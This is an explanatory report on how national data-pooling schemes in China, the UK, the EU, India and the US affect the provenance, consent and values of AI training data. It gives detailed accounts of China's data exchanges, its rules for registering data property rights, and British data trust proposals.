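# How national data pooling would change the provenance, consent and values of AI models

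## What is national data pooling, and which governments are trying it?

National data pooling means making data from many holders, such as ministries, hospitals, laboratories and factories, available for training artificial intelligence (AI) under one national body or one set of national rules. China, the United Kingdom, India and the United States run such programmes, and the European Union runs one across its member states. In most of these programmes, the data stay with the bodies that collected them, and the government brings together only a catalogue, technical standards or access rules. Much of the data consists of machine readings, medical scans, weather records and the output of physics simulations, rather than the kind of text that chatbots learn from.

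Governments often give a shortage of data as their reason for pooling it. The European Commission's *Data Union Strategy* (2025) cites one estimate that developers could use up the publicly available training data between 2026 and 2032, and another that the datasets behind large language models double in size about every six months. Public bodies and companies hold a great deal of data that no developer has used. No country has yet trained a leading general-purpose model mainly on a national pool, so the evidence on how pooling affects a model comes from related cases such as data marketplaces, health-record schemes and experiments on training data.

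Pooling could change the provenance of a model's training data, the consent for its use, and the model's values. Provenance is the record of where the data came from, under what terms, and how it was processed before training. Consent concerns whether the people behind the data have a say in how it is used. A model's values are the political, moral and cultural leanings that show in its answers and choices.

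### How a model gets its data now

Suppose a patient writes on a public web forum that a blood-pressure drug made her dizzy. A crawler, a program that follows links and saves a copy of each page, picks up her post. At this point, the provenance record contains only a web address, a date and perhaps a licence notice. Consent depends on whether the site operator posts a notice asking crawlers to stay away. The patient has no part in that decision, and many crawlers can ignore the notice. As for values, the crawl already leans towards the people and languages most common on the web.

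The developer then filters the text, removing duplicates, spam and pages in unwanted languages, and often runs a scoring program that discards text it rates as poor. Provenance can be lost at this stage, because software that merges copies of a page or strips its header may also remove the only sign of who wrote it. This is also the last stage at which withdrawing a post is easy, because the developer can just delete it from the file. The people who design the filter decide what counts as good text. A rule that favours encyclopaedic prose discards forum posts in which patients describe their illness in their own words.

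In pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, the model predicts the next small piece of a text from the pieces before it. An algorithm then adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to make the correct next piece slightly more likely. Repeating this over trillions of pieces gives the model its grammar, its facts and much of its outlook. The patient's post has now slightly changed the weights, but no index links those changes back to the post. If she deletes it from the forum, the finished model does not change.

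Post-training turns this text predictor into an assistant, and it is the stage where developers shape a model's values most deliberately. Contractors write sample answers for the model to copy, or rate its answers so that training can favour the better ones. Developers also set scored tasks and reward the behaviour that scores well. At this stage, provenance concerns who wrote the examples and under what instructions. Consent concerns the contractors and any users whose conversations the developer reuses.

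Governments want their pools to supply data for all of these stages. The April 2026 draft of the *Implementation Plan* (2026) from China's National Data Administration calls for datasets for pretraining, for post-training (both sample answers and reinforcement learning), and for evaluation. It describes labelling, which means attaching answers or descriptions to raw data, as "injecting knowledge and experience into training data".

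The same patient also has a hospital record, which no public crawler can reach. A national pool could give developers access to it, or to a version without her name. Its provenance would be far better than the forum post's, because the hospital knows what the record is, who made it and when. Consent would be harder, because she shared the information with her doctor to get treatment.

### The forms that pooling takes

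Data pooling, taken literally, means that one body copies everyone's data into its own central repository. The definition in the Commission's strategy covers this but also allows for a "shared environment", and most national programmes are of this second kind.

With a logically centralised catalogue, one body runs the catalogue, the standards and the access rules, while the data stay with their holders. Users search the catalogue and then fetch the data from the holders. A data exchange is a marketplace, in China usually supervised or owned by the state, where data products are sold after checks. In a data trust, independent trustees have a legal duty to decide who may use the data and for what purpose. A data space is a set of shared rules and technical connectors that lets organisations in one sector trade data while each continues to hold its own. A secure data environment is a controlled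 computer system where approved users analyse sensitive data without removing them. A developer can train a model inside one and, if the rules permit, take out the model but not the data.

The table gives the usual design of each. Particular schemes depart from it.

| Form | Who holds the data | Who grants access | What the log records | Who can refuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Central store | The central body | The central body | Deliveries in, queries and downloads out | The central body; the first holder only before handing data over |
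| Logically centralised catalogue | The original holders | The holders, under common rules | Descriptions of datasets and their updates; often not their use | The holder, unless a law compels it |
| Data exchange | The seller, or the exchange as host | The seller, after the exchange's checks | The parties, the product and the sale | The seller and the exchange |
| Data trust | The trust or the original holders | The trustees | Requests and the trustees' decisions | The trustees; members too, if the deed lets them withdraw |
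| Data space | Each member organisation | Each member, under shared rules | Transfers between connectors and their terms | Each member |
| Secure data environment | The operator or the original holder | An access committee or the holder | Who entered, what they ran, what they took out | The committee; the person, where the law gives an opt-out |

In nearly every row, the power to refuse belongs to an organisation. The person a record describes gets a say only where a trust deed or statute provides one. The logs cover only access to data, so an exchange can show that a firm bought a dataset on a given day, but there may be no record of which model the firm trained on it.

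Governments mix these forms. China combines a catalogue with exchanges, and Britain has a catalogue of open data and separate secure environments for health records.

### China

China has the largest programme by volume. The National Data Administration, the central agency for data policy, issued its plan for "high-quality industry datasets" on 3 June 2026 and published the text five days later. Hoffman (2026), in *Databases Centralized for AI Development*, counts 19 sectors and five "innovation areas" in the plan. The sectors include scientific research, manufacturing, farming, energy, transport, healthcare, education, finance, public security, urban governance and social credit, the system that uses court, tax and regulatory records to judge whether firms and people are trustworthy. The innovation areas are low-altitude aviation, robots and other AI with a body, autonomous driving, the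 ocean economy and biomanufacturing. The April draft had 18 sectors and did not include social credit.

By 2028 the agency wants validated datasets across these fields. Jiang (2026) reported in *The world faces an AI data crunch* that they are to span text, code, images, audio and video, for training systems that reason, act as agents and control robots. According to *National Data Administration Launches Six Major Actions* (People's Posts and Telecommunications News, 2026), the final plan kept the draft's six lines of action: more supply, better labelling, higher quality, wider use, central management services and a market for the results. But the final plan was less ambitious than the draft, in which officials had proposed widening fair use under copyright. In *NDA's sectoral AI datasets plan gets less ambitious* (2026), Trivium China took this as a sign that officials are struggling with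 intellectual property in training data.

Officials describe the arrangement they want as "physically distributed but logically centralized". Hoffman traces the phrase, which predates the current AI boom, to a 2015 government outline on big data. At that time it referred to sharing records between departments, and an official network already linked 118 central government units. The new tool for this arrangement is the National Dataset Management Service Platform, which the National Data Development Research Institute built and runs under the agency's guidance. It has been on trial since 29 April 2026. Officials use it to manage the catalogue and monitor progress in building datasets. Suppliers publish their datasets there and have their quality evaluated, and users search for and retrieve datasets.

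The platform may gather less of the data itself than the slogan suggests. Hoffman writes that it is meant to aggregate data from across government agencies for model training, but the functions she lists are mostly those of a catalogue with quality control. In the April draft, the agency wrote of connecting "dataset catalogs and supply and demand". A catalogue still gives the central government a good deal of power, because the plan extends oversight to a dataset's whole life, from collection and cleaning through labelling and evaluation to audit. An official can therefore know that a dataset exists, who made it and how it scored without holding a copy. The agency also encourages data holders to sell through the state-supervised exchanges.

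In June 2025 the agency counted more than 35,000 high-quality datasets, totaling over 400 petabytes (a petabyte is a million gigabytes). By the end of June 2026 the official figures were about 120,000 datasets and over 1,565 petabytes, according to *China builds around 120,000 high-quality datasets* (2026) by Xinhua, the state news agency. The volume had risen by more than 60 percent in a single quarter. Xinhua put the total at about 547 times the digital holdings of the National Library of China. The average dataset would be about 13 terabytes. This much data cannot be mainly text, and images, video and sensor readings probably make up most of it.

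These figures count what exists around the country, by the agency's own definition of quality, and do not show how many developers have trained anything on the data. Officials seem aware of the gap. At a meeting in Xiamen in November 2026, the agency's message was that model companies used to ask whether data existed at all and now ask for data that are right, sufficient and good, according to *国家数据局：加快推进高质量数据集建设* (Qiu, 2026) in the People's Daily.

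Chinese technical standards from August 2025 sort such datasets into three tiers. General knowledge comes from encyclopaedias and internet platforms, and industry general knowledge comes from academic papers, reports and official documents. Both are rated low in sensitivity. Industry professional knowledge comes from organisations' internal business systems and is rated highly sensitive. The June plan is about industry data, and in the draft the agency named the two industry tiers as its subject. The effort therefore goes largely into material that a web crawler would not have found, much of which its owners have reasons to keep private.

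### The United Kingdom

The British programme is far smaller. The Labour Party promised a "National Data Library" in its 2024 election manifesto, and officials spent about two years working out what that might be. The UK government's *National Data Library* (2026), a progress update from January, gives a budget of over £100 million, within £1.9 billion for digital priorities over the spending period. According to the OECD's *UK National Data Library (NDL)* (2026), the government also paid for a £650,000 architecture design based on a federated model, which provides shared infrastructure for access without centralising the data.

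The UK's National Data Library appears to have launched in June 2026. The journalist O'Malley, in *We finally (sort of) know what the National Data Library is*, interviewed the digital minister on the day of the relaunch, 5 June 2026, and Wray, in *UK launches National Data Library with early years kickstarter project*, reported the launch as news on 11 June. The government's *National Data Library Expert Advisory Group* (2026) gives the launch date as June 2025, but the year looks like a slip. It cannot be right, because the January 2026 update still describes work to create the library, and ministers set up the advisory group to help design it only in September 2025.

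The library opened that day as a new version of data.gov.uk, the government's open-data website since 2010. The minister, Ian Murray, called it "the top skin for what we've already got". It has curated collections, a manual for public servants who work with data, and the old directory, which, as *About the National Data Library* explains, links to data that departments, councils and other bodies publish elsewhere. By October 2026 the team had put up more than 70 collection pages on seven themes, including transport, the environment and land, according to *The National Data Library roadmap* (2026). It had also removed over 60,000 broken links. In Data in Government's *What's changing on data.gov.uk and why* (2026), officials reported that at least a quarter of the directory's links had led to error pages and that some datasets belonged to organisations that no longer exist.

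The roadmap also lists what is outside its present scope. The team will not host data, provide tools for exchanging them, or require any department to publish data or follow a standard. Murray told O'Malley that departments would keep holding their own data and that his approach was "more carrot than stick". O'Malley thinks this is the launch's biggest missed opportunity. He contrasts it with the early 2010s, when the Government Digital Service could make departments follow its rules because it could approve or block their digital spending.

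The UK government's *Faster support for children to get school ready*, the press release that accompanied the relaunch, states that the library offers only non-personal, aggregated data, such as traffic levels. Murray hopes for more, including services that bring a citizen's own records together, and five "kickstarter" projects are testing ways to join up data on matters such as energy bills and social care. For now, researchers who want sensitive data use secure environments, such as the one Genomics England runs for genetic and clinical data. The Health Data Research Service, with up to £600 million from the government and the Wellcome Trust, a medical charity, is due to start delivery by December 2026 and to be fully operational in December 2030. These are closer than the library to a pool on which someone might train a medical model.

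An outside test gives some idea of how usable the public data are. The Open Data Institute, a non-profit that campaigns for better access to data, built a prototype called NDL-Lite before the official launch. *Prototyping an AI-ready National Data Library* describes how the institute collected open data from six government sources and restructured them so that AI systems could read them. DIGIT reported that the work took four months. *Why AI agents are ignoring government data*, by the institute's research director, Simperl, gives the size of the result as 38 gigabytes in more than 100,000 files, which is small enough to fit on a phone.

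The team then gave AI agents, programs that search and analyse on their own, access to the collection. In one trial, an agent combined official figures on electric-vehicle chargers with transcripts of parliamentary debates and produced a short report on business prospects in rural charging in under a minute. The agents did badly with crime statistics. A search returned datasets that looked relevant but were mostly releases from single local authorities, which nobody could compare or add up because they lacked a common standard. One important Home Office dataset had not been updated since 2018, and the newer version was not available through the interface the prototype used. Horton (2026) reported in *UK public data ‘not yet usable’ for AI* that when official data were hard to use, the agents turned to news articles or commercial databases. Economic data from the Office for National Statistics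 were much easier to use because they had clear titles and consistent formats.

NDL-Lite tested how agents look things up, and nobody trained a model on the collection, so the result is only indirect evidence of how a pool affects a model's training. It suggests that a catalogue achieves little when its entries are vague or stale, and a developer assembling a training set would run into the same missing descriptions. The institute has argued since 2024 that the library must start with data quality, so the findings support its own case, but the government's figures also support what it found about the state of the directory.

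The advisory group ended in September 2026, a year after it began. Its members came from industry, universities and civil society, and included the epidemiologist Cathie Sudlow and the technology critic Rachel Coldicutt. They could question and advise but not make decisions. Civil Service World's *Burnham merges DBT with DSIT and gives ‘digital’ back to DCMS* (2026) reported that in July the government broke up the technology department that had set up the group and moved the digital brief to the culture department. The library is now based there, under the Government Chief Data Officer, who draws on external advisers and the data chiefs of other departments.

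### The European Union, India and the United States

The European Union is building on its data spaces, where sharing is voluntary and each participant sets conditions. Between 2021 and 2024 the Commission put €336 million into 14 of them, in fields such as health, farming, energy and manufacturing. The Data Union Strategy of November 2025 adds about €100 million from 2026 and a new kind of institution, the data lab, meant to link the data spaces with AI developers. Labs would help organisations clean and label their data, combine it with data from others, and replace names with codes before training. *The EU digital package* (2025), from GÉANT, the network that connects European universities, describes the order of work, with healthcare, manufacturing, energy and climate first, followed by languages, cybersecurity and cultural heritage.

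Progress is hard to measure from outside. According to Čechmanová's (2026) notes in *IGLO WG Digital* from a February 2026 meeting in Brussels, the timetable had data labs starting from the last quarter of 2025. The European Commission's strategy page, last updated on 5 November 2026, still lists "launching the first data labs" as an initiative and does not say how many labs are operating. The European Health Data Space will take longer, with the secondary use of most health data (use for a purpose other than the patient's own care) due from March 2029.

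India's AIKosh is a website where developers can find datasets, ready-made models and tools to try them out. The government opened it on 6 March 2025 for non-personal and anonymised data, according to IMPRI's *IndiaAI Datasets Platform (AIKosh) 2025*. It started with about 300 datasets. In February 2026 the Press Information Bureau (PIB) counted 7,541 datasets and 273 models across 20 sectors. By 2 August there were 13,970 datasets, 329 models and about 27,000 registered users, according to IMPRI's *Accessing AI Data*. Users had made 55,706 downloads, roughly four for each dataset, which suggests that many datasets are little used. The platform's budget is just under 200 crore rupees (2 billion) out of about 10,372 crore for the whole IndiaAI Mission, which allots more than twenty times as much to computing power.

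A second Indian scheme is for data too sensitive for a public website. Business Standard's *India proposes framework to unlock data for AI training, protect privacy* (2026) reported on 30 October that a government draft proposes secure data environments with privacy safeguards for AI training. The draft is part of the Data Empowerment and Protection Architecture, or DEPA. The electronics and information technology ministry launched a handbook for it the following day, according to Hindustan Times' *Govt rolls out data-sharing framework to boost AI training while protecting privacy* (2026). If developers take it up, India will have both an open catalogue and secure environments for sensitive data, much as Britain does.

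The nearest equivalent in the United States is the Genesis Mission, which the Department of Energy leads. President Trump created it by executive order in November 2025 to double the country's scientific productivity within a decade. The order gave the department 120 days to plan how to bring in datasets from federally funded research, other agencies, universities and companies, according to the American Nuclear Society's *White House to consolidate data and research under AI-driven Genesis Mission*.

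In the May 2026 slides *AI as a National Instrument for Science, Energy, and Security*, Grisham (2026), one of the two leaders of the mission's data team, describes a federated design. Each laboratory or programme keeps responsibility for curating its data and controlling access, so "consolidate" was too strong a word. To take part, a data holder accepts a "data contract" and meets minimum standards of description. These have three levels: a machine-readable catalogue entry; a data card, which explains a dataset's background, structure and terms of reuse; and, for the best published datasets, a full data sheet, which people write by hand to record what the scientists know about the dataset's limits. Users get access through one common gateway. In its April fact sheet, *Genesis Mission Data Team*, the Department of Energy promises licensing, auditability and digital provenance as part of the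 same system. On paper, this is the most detailed provenance scheme of the five programmes.

Grisham acknowledges that several issues remain unsolved, including agreements with universities and companies on data use, rules for AI agents as opposed to human users, and "mosaic effects", in which individually harmless datasets reveal something secret when a user combines them. Mosaic effects become a bigger problem as the pool works better.

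For the Genesis Mission's first anniversary, the Department of Energy's *FACT SHEET* (2026) reported 297 research projects at 369 institutions, participation by 20 federal agencies, and $2.5 billion in AI tools and computing from partners. These figures don't measure how much data has become available. GovCIO Media & Research's *More agencies join Genesis Mission to further AI-enabled research* reports that a shared platform called the American Science Cloud gives 342 organisations access to datasets, models and computing across the national laboratories. In Zhang's *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In* (2026), Darío Gil, who leads the mission, spoke of an "Internet of Science" and rejected reports that his office was diverting other research funds to the mission.

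### Text, labels and machine-made data

A model is unlikely to pick up a political outlook from turbine readings or protein structures. Questions about values therefore apply mostly to the text in these pools, some images, and the labels people add.

Some of the pooled data is text. The Commission wants to make 30 million digitised cultural objects available for AI training and to widen access to court decisions and legislation through a legal data space. One of the British kickstarters is looking at how to prepare legal records from the National Archives for AI systems, so that small firms can get cheap guidance. China's lowest tier, general knowledge, draws on the same encyclopaedias and internet platforms that developers already crawl. China's technical standards for these datasets also exclude content that violates "socialist core values".

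Data labelling brings human judgement into AI models on a large scale. According to Xinhua, seven Chinese pilot cities employ about 140,000 people in labelling, and they have processed more than 119 petabytes of data. The National Data Administration wants to move from simple tags towards work by specialists, who would record the steps of a judgement as well as its result. A radiologist who marks up a scan in this way passes on a professional way of thinking, while someone who grades answers about history or family life also passes on values.

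Some of the pooled data will be synthetic, meaning that a model or simulator generated them. The Chinese draft calls for synthetic data wherever real data are scarce or expensive to collect, and the Commission expects its data labs to produce them too. Grisham proposes that the Genesis platform could store every "thought" and response of its AI systems to improve later models. A careful catalogue can record which model produced an item and when. To know what that model was trained on, a user would also need the provenance record of its training data, which may be very sparse if the developer built the model from a web crawl.

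## What have China's data exchanges shown?

A data exchange should record where data came from better than most other kinds of pool do, because every sale has a named seller, a named buyer and a contract. China opened its first exchange in 2015 and had more than 60 by early 2025. These exchanges keep detailed records of the data traded on them, but most companies trade their data elsewhere.

### One dataset's route through an exchange

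In April 2023 the Guiyang Big Data Exchange, in the south-western province of Guizhou, announced the first sale of personal data on a Chinese exchange. Hao Huo, a company that matches workers to jobs online, sold a product it had made from job seekers' résumés. *Unprecedented*, an account of the sale by the law firm Hogan Lovells, gives enough detail to follow the data from start to finish.

Hao Huo and its buyers first had to register with the exchange, which reviewed each company and considered whether its data security was good enough for the planned trade. At this stage, the exchange had recorded information about the companies but not yet about the data.

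A local law firm certified by the exchange then reviewed the product for compliance, the step that covers the data's origin and the permission to use it. The job seekers had uploaded their own résumés. Hao Huo used a separate tick box to ask for consent to sell them, after showing users an agreement that gave them the property right in their data, the right to withdraw at any time and a share of the revenue. The lawyers concluded that the company had legal grounds for collecting and processing the data. Such an opinion covers the procedure as a whole, so an auditor would probably have to go back to Hao Huo to learn what any one person had agreed to.

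Exchanges differ in how closely they check applications. *数据交易所的双重属性及规则建构* (Hou and Shi, 2026), a legal study of the exchanges, reports that the Shanghai exchange checks only an application's form and leaves the substance to outside firms. The Guiyang exchange reviews substance itself, but only how the seller processed the data.

The exchange then set a reference price with its own pricing tool and listed the product. *Better Governance to Unleash the Value of Data* (He and Arcesati, 2023) describes a typical listing as a short overview with the intended uses and how to bid. Guiyang also requires the seller to limit what buyers may do with the product, so there is a record of the permitted use, in this case matching people to jobs.

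When employers came forward, the sale triggered another review, this time of the buyer's purpose, any national security concerns and the main terms of the contract. The employers paid through the exchange, which did not publicly name them. They received the results of "privacy computing", calculations that keep the underlying records hidden, but not the résumés themselves. Guiyang's rules forbade them to pass the product on unless they made a new one that went beyond it. A trained model would presumably count as a new product, in which case the rules would not stop a developer from selling it.

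The log of a sale remains after the data is delivered. Under the Data Security Law of 2021, an intermediary must require the seller to explain where the data came from, must verify the identities of both sides, and must keep records of the checks and the deal. The Shanghai Municipal Economy and Information Technology Commission's *Interim Procedures of Shanghai Municipality for the Administration of Data Trading Venues* (2023) also required exchanges to store their data for at least 20 years and give the commission remote access to their systems. Those rules expired in April 2025, but Hou and Shi found the same 20-year minimum in Hubei and Inner Mongolia. A complete log would show who sold what to whom, for what purpose, and which legal opinion supported the sale.

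The résumé sale is the best-documented case, but an unusual one. He and Arcesati knew of no other like it. China's personal information law, also from 2021, requires each person's informed consent before their data passes between organisations, which has kept most personal data off the exchanges.

A deal on the Beijing exchange in February 2022 is closer to everyday AI development. Holomatic, a self-driving start-up, recorded road scenes from its cars, cleaned the footage and removed sensitive details. Speechocean, a data company, labelled the footage and returned more than 100,000 frames for training. The exchange introduced the two firms and helped review the data's source and intended use. The provenance is excellent, mainly because Holomatic filmed the roads itself and was in effect buying a labelling service.

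### From Guiyang to the trial rules of 2026

The Guiyang exchange opened in April 2015 with a target of RMB 20 billion in trade a year (a US dollar is about 6.75 renminbi, or RMB). By 2020 it was trading less than RMB 5 million a year, which is less than one four-thousandth of the target. Dozens of other cities and provinces had followed it with little more success. In 2021 the technology news site TechNode identified 15 exchanges, planned or open, and found datasets for sale on only four. The datasets included 303 hours of recorded speech and a collection of adult faces for training AI. Most of the data on offer came from the state, and none came from Tencent, JD or any other big private company.

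These early exchanges were "empty shells", according to He and Arcesati. Sellers had no agreed way to price data or show that they had the right to sell it, and until 2021 China had no general laws on data security or personal information. The black market for data did much better, and Peking University researchers estimated that it would reach RMB 150 billion in 2021.

The government then started again with more state control. Beijing and Shanghai opened new exchanges in 2021 and Shenzhen in 2022, and Guiyang's exchange passed from private control to full state ownership. In December 2022 the Communist Party's Central Committee and the State Council, China's cabinet, issued a policy document generally known as the "Data Twenty Articles". It called for more data sharing and an end to "data monopolies", while restricting the sharing of classified and personally identifiable information. It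 also divided rights over data into several parts, so that companies could trade data without first settling who owned it, and separated exchanges from data dealers, much as a stock exchange is separate from the brokers who use it.

Trade picked up, and Guiyang's volume reached RMB 2 billion in 2023, about 400 times its 2020 level. But government agencies and state-owned companies accounted for most of the data sold there, according to *The People's Republic of Data* (2026), a brief from the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC), which advises the US Congress. Elsewhere, He and Arcesati found similar patterns. In one showcase deal, a bank lent RMB 10 million to an AI company in Shenzhen on the basis of its listed data products, after the city government and its financial regulators told the bank to. It is therefore hard to say how much of the revival was voluntary.

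Local governments also kept opening exchanges, many of which announced a first deal and then little else. In February 2026 four central agencies, including the National Data Administration, changed course and set out to strictly limit the number of exchanges and merge some of them. In July the National Data Administration published trial rules for registering data property rights, *数据产权登记工作指引（试行）*, which apply nationwide whether or not the owner of a certificate ever uses an exchange.

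### How much trade passes through the exchanges?

According to a USCC brief, the share of data transactions made or registered on official exchanges rose from under 5 percent in 2021 to around 20 percent in 2024. The brief puts the whole market at more than RMB 200 billion a year. These figures are hard to reconcile with the exchanges' own volumes. In 2023 Shenzhen traded RMB 5 billion, Guiyang and Beijing 2 billion each, and Shanghai 1.1 billion. Their total of about RMB 10 billion is only about 5 percent of the market.

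Part of the gap may come from comparing different years. A state-backed research centre cited by He and Arcesati expected the market to grow from RMB 81.5 billion in 2021 to RMB 198.9 billion in 2025. At a steady growth rate, the market would have been worth about RMB 127 billion in 2023, and the four exchanges' share would have been 8 percent.

The smaller exchanges do not close the gap either. USCC lists 16 exchanges, most with running totals since they opened, and the largest reported figure for each adds up to about RMB 37 billion. A fifth of the market in 2024 alone would have been between RMB 32 and 40 billion. The true sum is higher than 37 billion, because the running totals stop at different dates and Shenzhen's figure covers only one year. Even so, the exchanges are unlikely to have handled as much in 2024 as in most of their previous history.

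The most likely explanation is that the words "or register" make the reported share include deals that two companies agreed privately and then entered at an exchange, perhaps to get a certificate or to please a local government. The published volumes may or may not include these deals. The share could also refer to the number of deals rather than their value. The difference between trading through an exchange and only registering there matters for provenance, because a deal that the parties only registered may never have gone through the reviews that Hao Huo's product did.

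Fu and Zheng (2025) report in *Why Have "On-Exchange" Data Trading Institutions Performed Poorly?* that some exchanges with little genuine business inflate their trading figures by "transferring" or "padding" transactions. If this is common, even the 5 percent figure is too high.

Staff of a rival government wrote the American brief. They present Chinese data policy as part of a contest for national power and end by asking Congress to consider a national data strategy, so they have some reason to make China's efforts look formidable. Yet they are mostly critical of the exchanges, describing trade as "muted" and the quality of datasets as poor. They also acknowledge that their figures for volumes come from scattered Chinese reports, some of which conflict. Chinese scholars are at least as critical, and the decision in February to merge exchanges suggests that officials broadly agree with them.

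### Why companies trade elsewhere

Fu and Zheng trace the poor results to an immature market and give five reasons. Data deals are usually part of other business, so there is often no separate product to bring to an exchange. Holomatic, for example, paid to have its own footage labelled. Data products are not standardised, and there is no uniform way to value them. Several parties may have rights in the same data, and data are easy to copy, so it is hard to reach an agreement that holds. Buyers and sellers know different things about the data, which makes searching and bargaining expensive. Finally, a sale can harm third parties, and this risk deters companies.

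One form of the fourth reason is what Hou and Shi discuss as the Arrow information paradox, after the economist Kenneth Arrow. A buyer cannot judge what information is worth without seeing it, but has less reason to pay after seeing it. An exchange can help by having a third party vouch for the data, but this adds to the cost of the sale, and private dealers can often do without a third party.

Exchanges could in principle solve some of these problems, but Fu and Zheng find that the new ones have not. They say this is because the exchanges drifted from their original aims, offered weak services, and overlapped with existing intermediaries. They also observe that data trading does not necessarily need an exchange.

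The most valuable data often belong to companies that do not want to sell. USCC reports that China's large technology firms see their data as a competitive advantage and distrust the state-run exchanges, especially since the government's crackdown on the sector began in 2020. These firms also have less need to trade. Zhang and Tian (2026), in *数据要素价值实现的平台范式、潜在风险与治理规制*, argue that a large internet platform avoids the cost of defining rights, checking quality and enforcing contracts by using data within its own network of businesses. Partners share the revenue without having to price the data.

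USCC describes the datasets on local exchanges as often duplicated and of low quality. Its brief also reports that 85 percent of the data on open government platforms was incomplete in 2023. That figure covers free public data, not data for sale, but public bodies supply much of what the exchanges list. Poor listings keep buyers away, and without buyers good sellers have little reason to join. At the end of 2025, the head of the National Data Administration reported at least 4,000 exchanges, infrastructure operators and data merchants with just over 13,000 products, or about three each.

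Researchers disagree about the remedy. In *我国数据流通服务体系研究* (2026), Liu, Wei and Liu, two of whom work for the Shanghai and Jiangsu exchanges, propose a national exchange, with most of the others becoming trading companies below it. Fu and Zheng want the government to stop pushing deals onto exchanges, accept any lawful form of trade, and concentrate on basic rules and the supply of public data. Fu and Zheng have the stronger case. A national exchange would probably reduce duplication and make data easier to find, but it would not make Holomatic's footage a standard product or give Tencent a reason to sell.

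### Rights without an owner

A seller normally has to own what it sells, but ownership of data is hard to establish. A taxi journey, for example, produces data that the passenger, the driver, the app company and perhaps the city could all claim. The Data Twenty Articles avoided the question of ownership by dividing the rights to data, and the trial rules of July 2026 define each right. The right to hold data allows a company to keep lawfully obtained data or have someone else keep them. The right to use data allows it to process and analyse them, including to make new data. The right to manage data allows it to supply them to others, for example by sale or licence, or to pledge them as collateral for a loan. USCC compares the arrangement to the one for urban land in China, where the state owns the land and others trade the right to use it.

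Under the trial rules, several parties can hold the same right over the same data at once. A company can register all three rights over data it lawfully collects in its business. It can also register data it has crawled from public websites, provided it did not break through technical protections, disrupt the site or harm anyone's lawful interests. It gets the rights to hold and use the crawled data, and it may sell a product made from them if the product does not substantially substitute for the original site's own.

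On paper, people have a claim to the data that describe them. An individual can register data she has lawfully generated or obtained, and if she contracts with a company to collect data about her activities, she is entitled to obtain and register those data too. But the rights are not exclusive, so her certificate would not cancel the company's. In practice, USCC points out, the profits go at least in the short run to whoever collects or processes the data. Hao Huo's job seekers received a share because the company offered them one.

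They can object to a registration, but they may never hear of it. The registrar, a body approved by the National Data Administration, posts the applicant's name, the dataset's name, a summary and any restrictions on a national website for five working days. The suggested limits on the model form are 40 characters for the name and 400 for the summary. A patient would have to guess from these few lines that her hospital's records were involved. An applicant who has a good reason can ask the registrar not to post the notice. The rules set no deadline for objecting after registration. Someone who thinks that an entry is wrong, or that the rights are in dispute, can submit preliminary evidence through the national system, and the registrar may then change or cancel the entry. Before approving a dataset, the registrar must also check that any personal data comply with the personal information law.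 It is doubtful how much protection this check gives, since Zhu (2026) argues in *功能主義視角下個人數據交易安全風險治理的進路轉向與構造* that China's several laws on the subject have left the risks of trading personal data poorly controlled.

Companies want certificates for financial reasons that have little to do with tracing data. Since 2024 Chinese accounting rules have let them record data as an asset, and a certificate helps to show that they control it. Some have borrowed against their data. In June 2026 the government stopped approving new securities backed by data, because many issuers were local government financing companies using them to get around debt limits. Demand has also been strong under an older scheme that registers data as a form of intellectual property. By April 2026 Zhejiang province alone had received more than 80,000 applications and issued over 31,000 certificates, according to China IPR's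 *Data as Intellectual Property* (2026). That is more than twice the number of products that the head of the National Data Administration had counted across the country.

### How far the records reach

An exchange can log only the trades that pass through it, and between 80 and 95 percent of China's data trade takes place elsewhere, depending on which of the figures above is more accurate. Exchange logs also leave out data that a company collects and uses itself, and pages that it crawls from the web. A model developer may therefore have full documentation for one purchased dataset and none for the rest of its training data.

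Registration could cover more, because a company can register data it never intends to sell. The trial rules require the registrar to examine the source of each dataset. If the applicant obtained the data by agreement, the registrar checks that the contract grants the rights claimed. If the data was made from other data, the registrar first checks that the applicant was entitled to use the originals. The results go into a national system that is meant to be tamper-proof. Registrars must keep the files for at least 20 years, although a certificate is normally valid for no more than five.

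But registration is voluntary, and the form's entry for the source can be as short as "obtained by agreement" or "public data collected by automated programs". The registrar keeps the supporting documents. Applicants, parties with an interest in the matter and state bodies can consult them, but researchers and journalists have no general right of access. Exchanges and other services must accept a certificate and may not repeat the review without good reason. MLex's *China's trial data-property registry aims to lower costs for data trading* (2026) reported that this is one of the main aims of the rules. Avoiding repeat reviews saves money, but if a registrar wrongly approves a dataset, later buyers are less likely to find out.

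Applicants don't have to supply a digital fingerprint, a short code that is computed from a file and changes if anyone alters the file. Without one, an auditor could use the register to confirm that a company had registered a dataset under a certain name, but not that the files in a developer's training set were the registered ones.

The rules also exclude data that party and government bodies collect in their official duties. Only products that authorised operators make from such data can enter the property register, after a separate registration on a platform for public data. The register would therefore cover a product made from court or tax records, but not the records themselves.

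## What have data trust pilots shown?

In a data trust, independent trustees decide who gets the data, whereas on a data exchange the seller does. The trustees owe a legal duty to the people or organisations the trust serves. The best-documented attempts to build a data trust are British. Most were short studies that ended with a design. One project went further and trained AI models on recordings from 15 choirs, but it was not a trust in the strict legal sense.

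### How a data trust works

In English law, a trust separates control of an asset from the benefit of it. If a woman (the settlor) leaves a house in trust for her grandson (the beneficiary), the trustees can let it and collect the rent, but they must use the money for him and cannot rent the house cheaply to themselves.

How to put data in trust is less obvious, because lawyers disagree about whether anyone can own data. *Bottom-up data Trusts*, a 2019 paper by the lawyer Delacroix and the computer scientist Lawrence, proposed that members instead put in their legal rights over the data about them, such as the rights under European law to move data to another service and, in some circumstances, to have it erased. The data could stay with a commercial storage company or under the member's own control. Members would usually be both settlors and beneficiaries, and the trustees would use the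 pooled rights to negotiate with companies, hospitals and researchers.

The trustees would owe the members undivided loyalty, a stricter duty than the "reasonable care" required under negligence law. They could take a fee but not profit from the data. A court could intervene on the members' behalf, and in a dispute the trustees would have to show they had acted properly. Delacroix and Lawrence conclude that a company with a business interest in people's data cannot be their trustee, just as a doctor should not earn commission on the drugs she prescribes.

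A contract gives people less protection than a trust, because one person can rarely bargain with a large company and usually has to accept its terms or go without the service. A government agency may have more power than a trust, but it answers to ministers and has to weigh the interests of the whole public. A body called a trust may not actually be one. The Tony Blair Institute's *A New National Purpose* proposes a "National Data Trust" for health records in which the government and the National Health Service (NHS) would own a majority and industry would invest. Those owners would have their own interests in the data.

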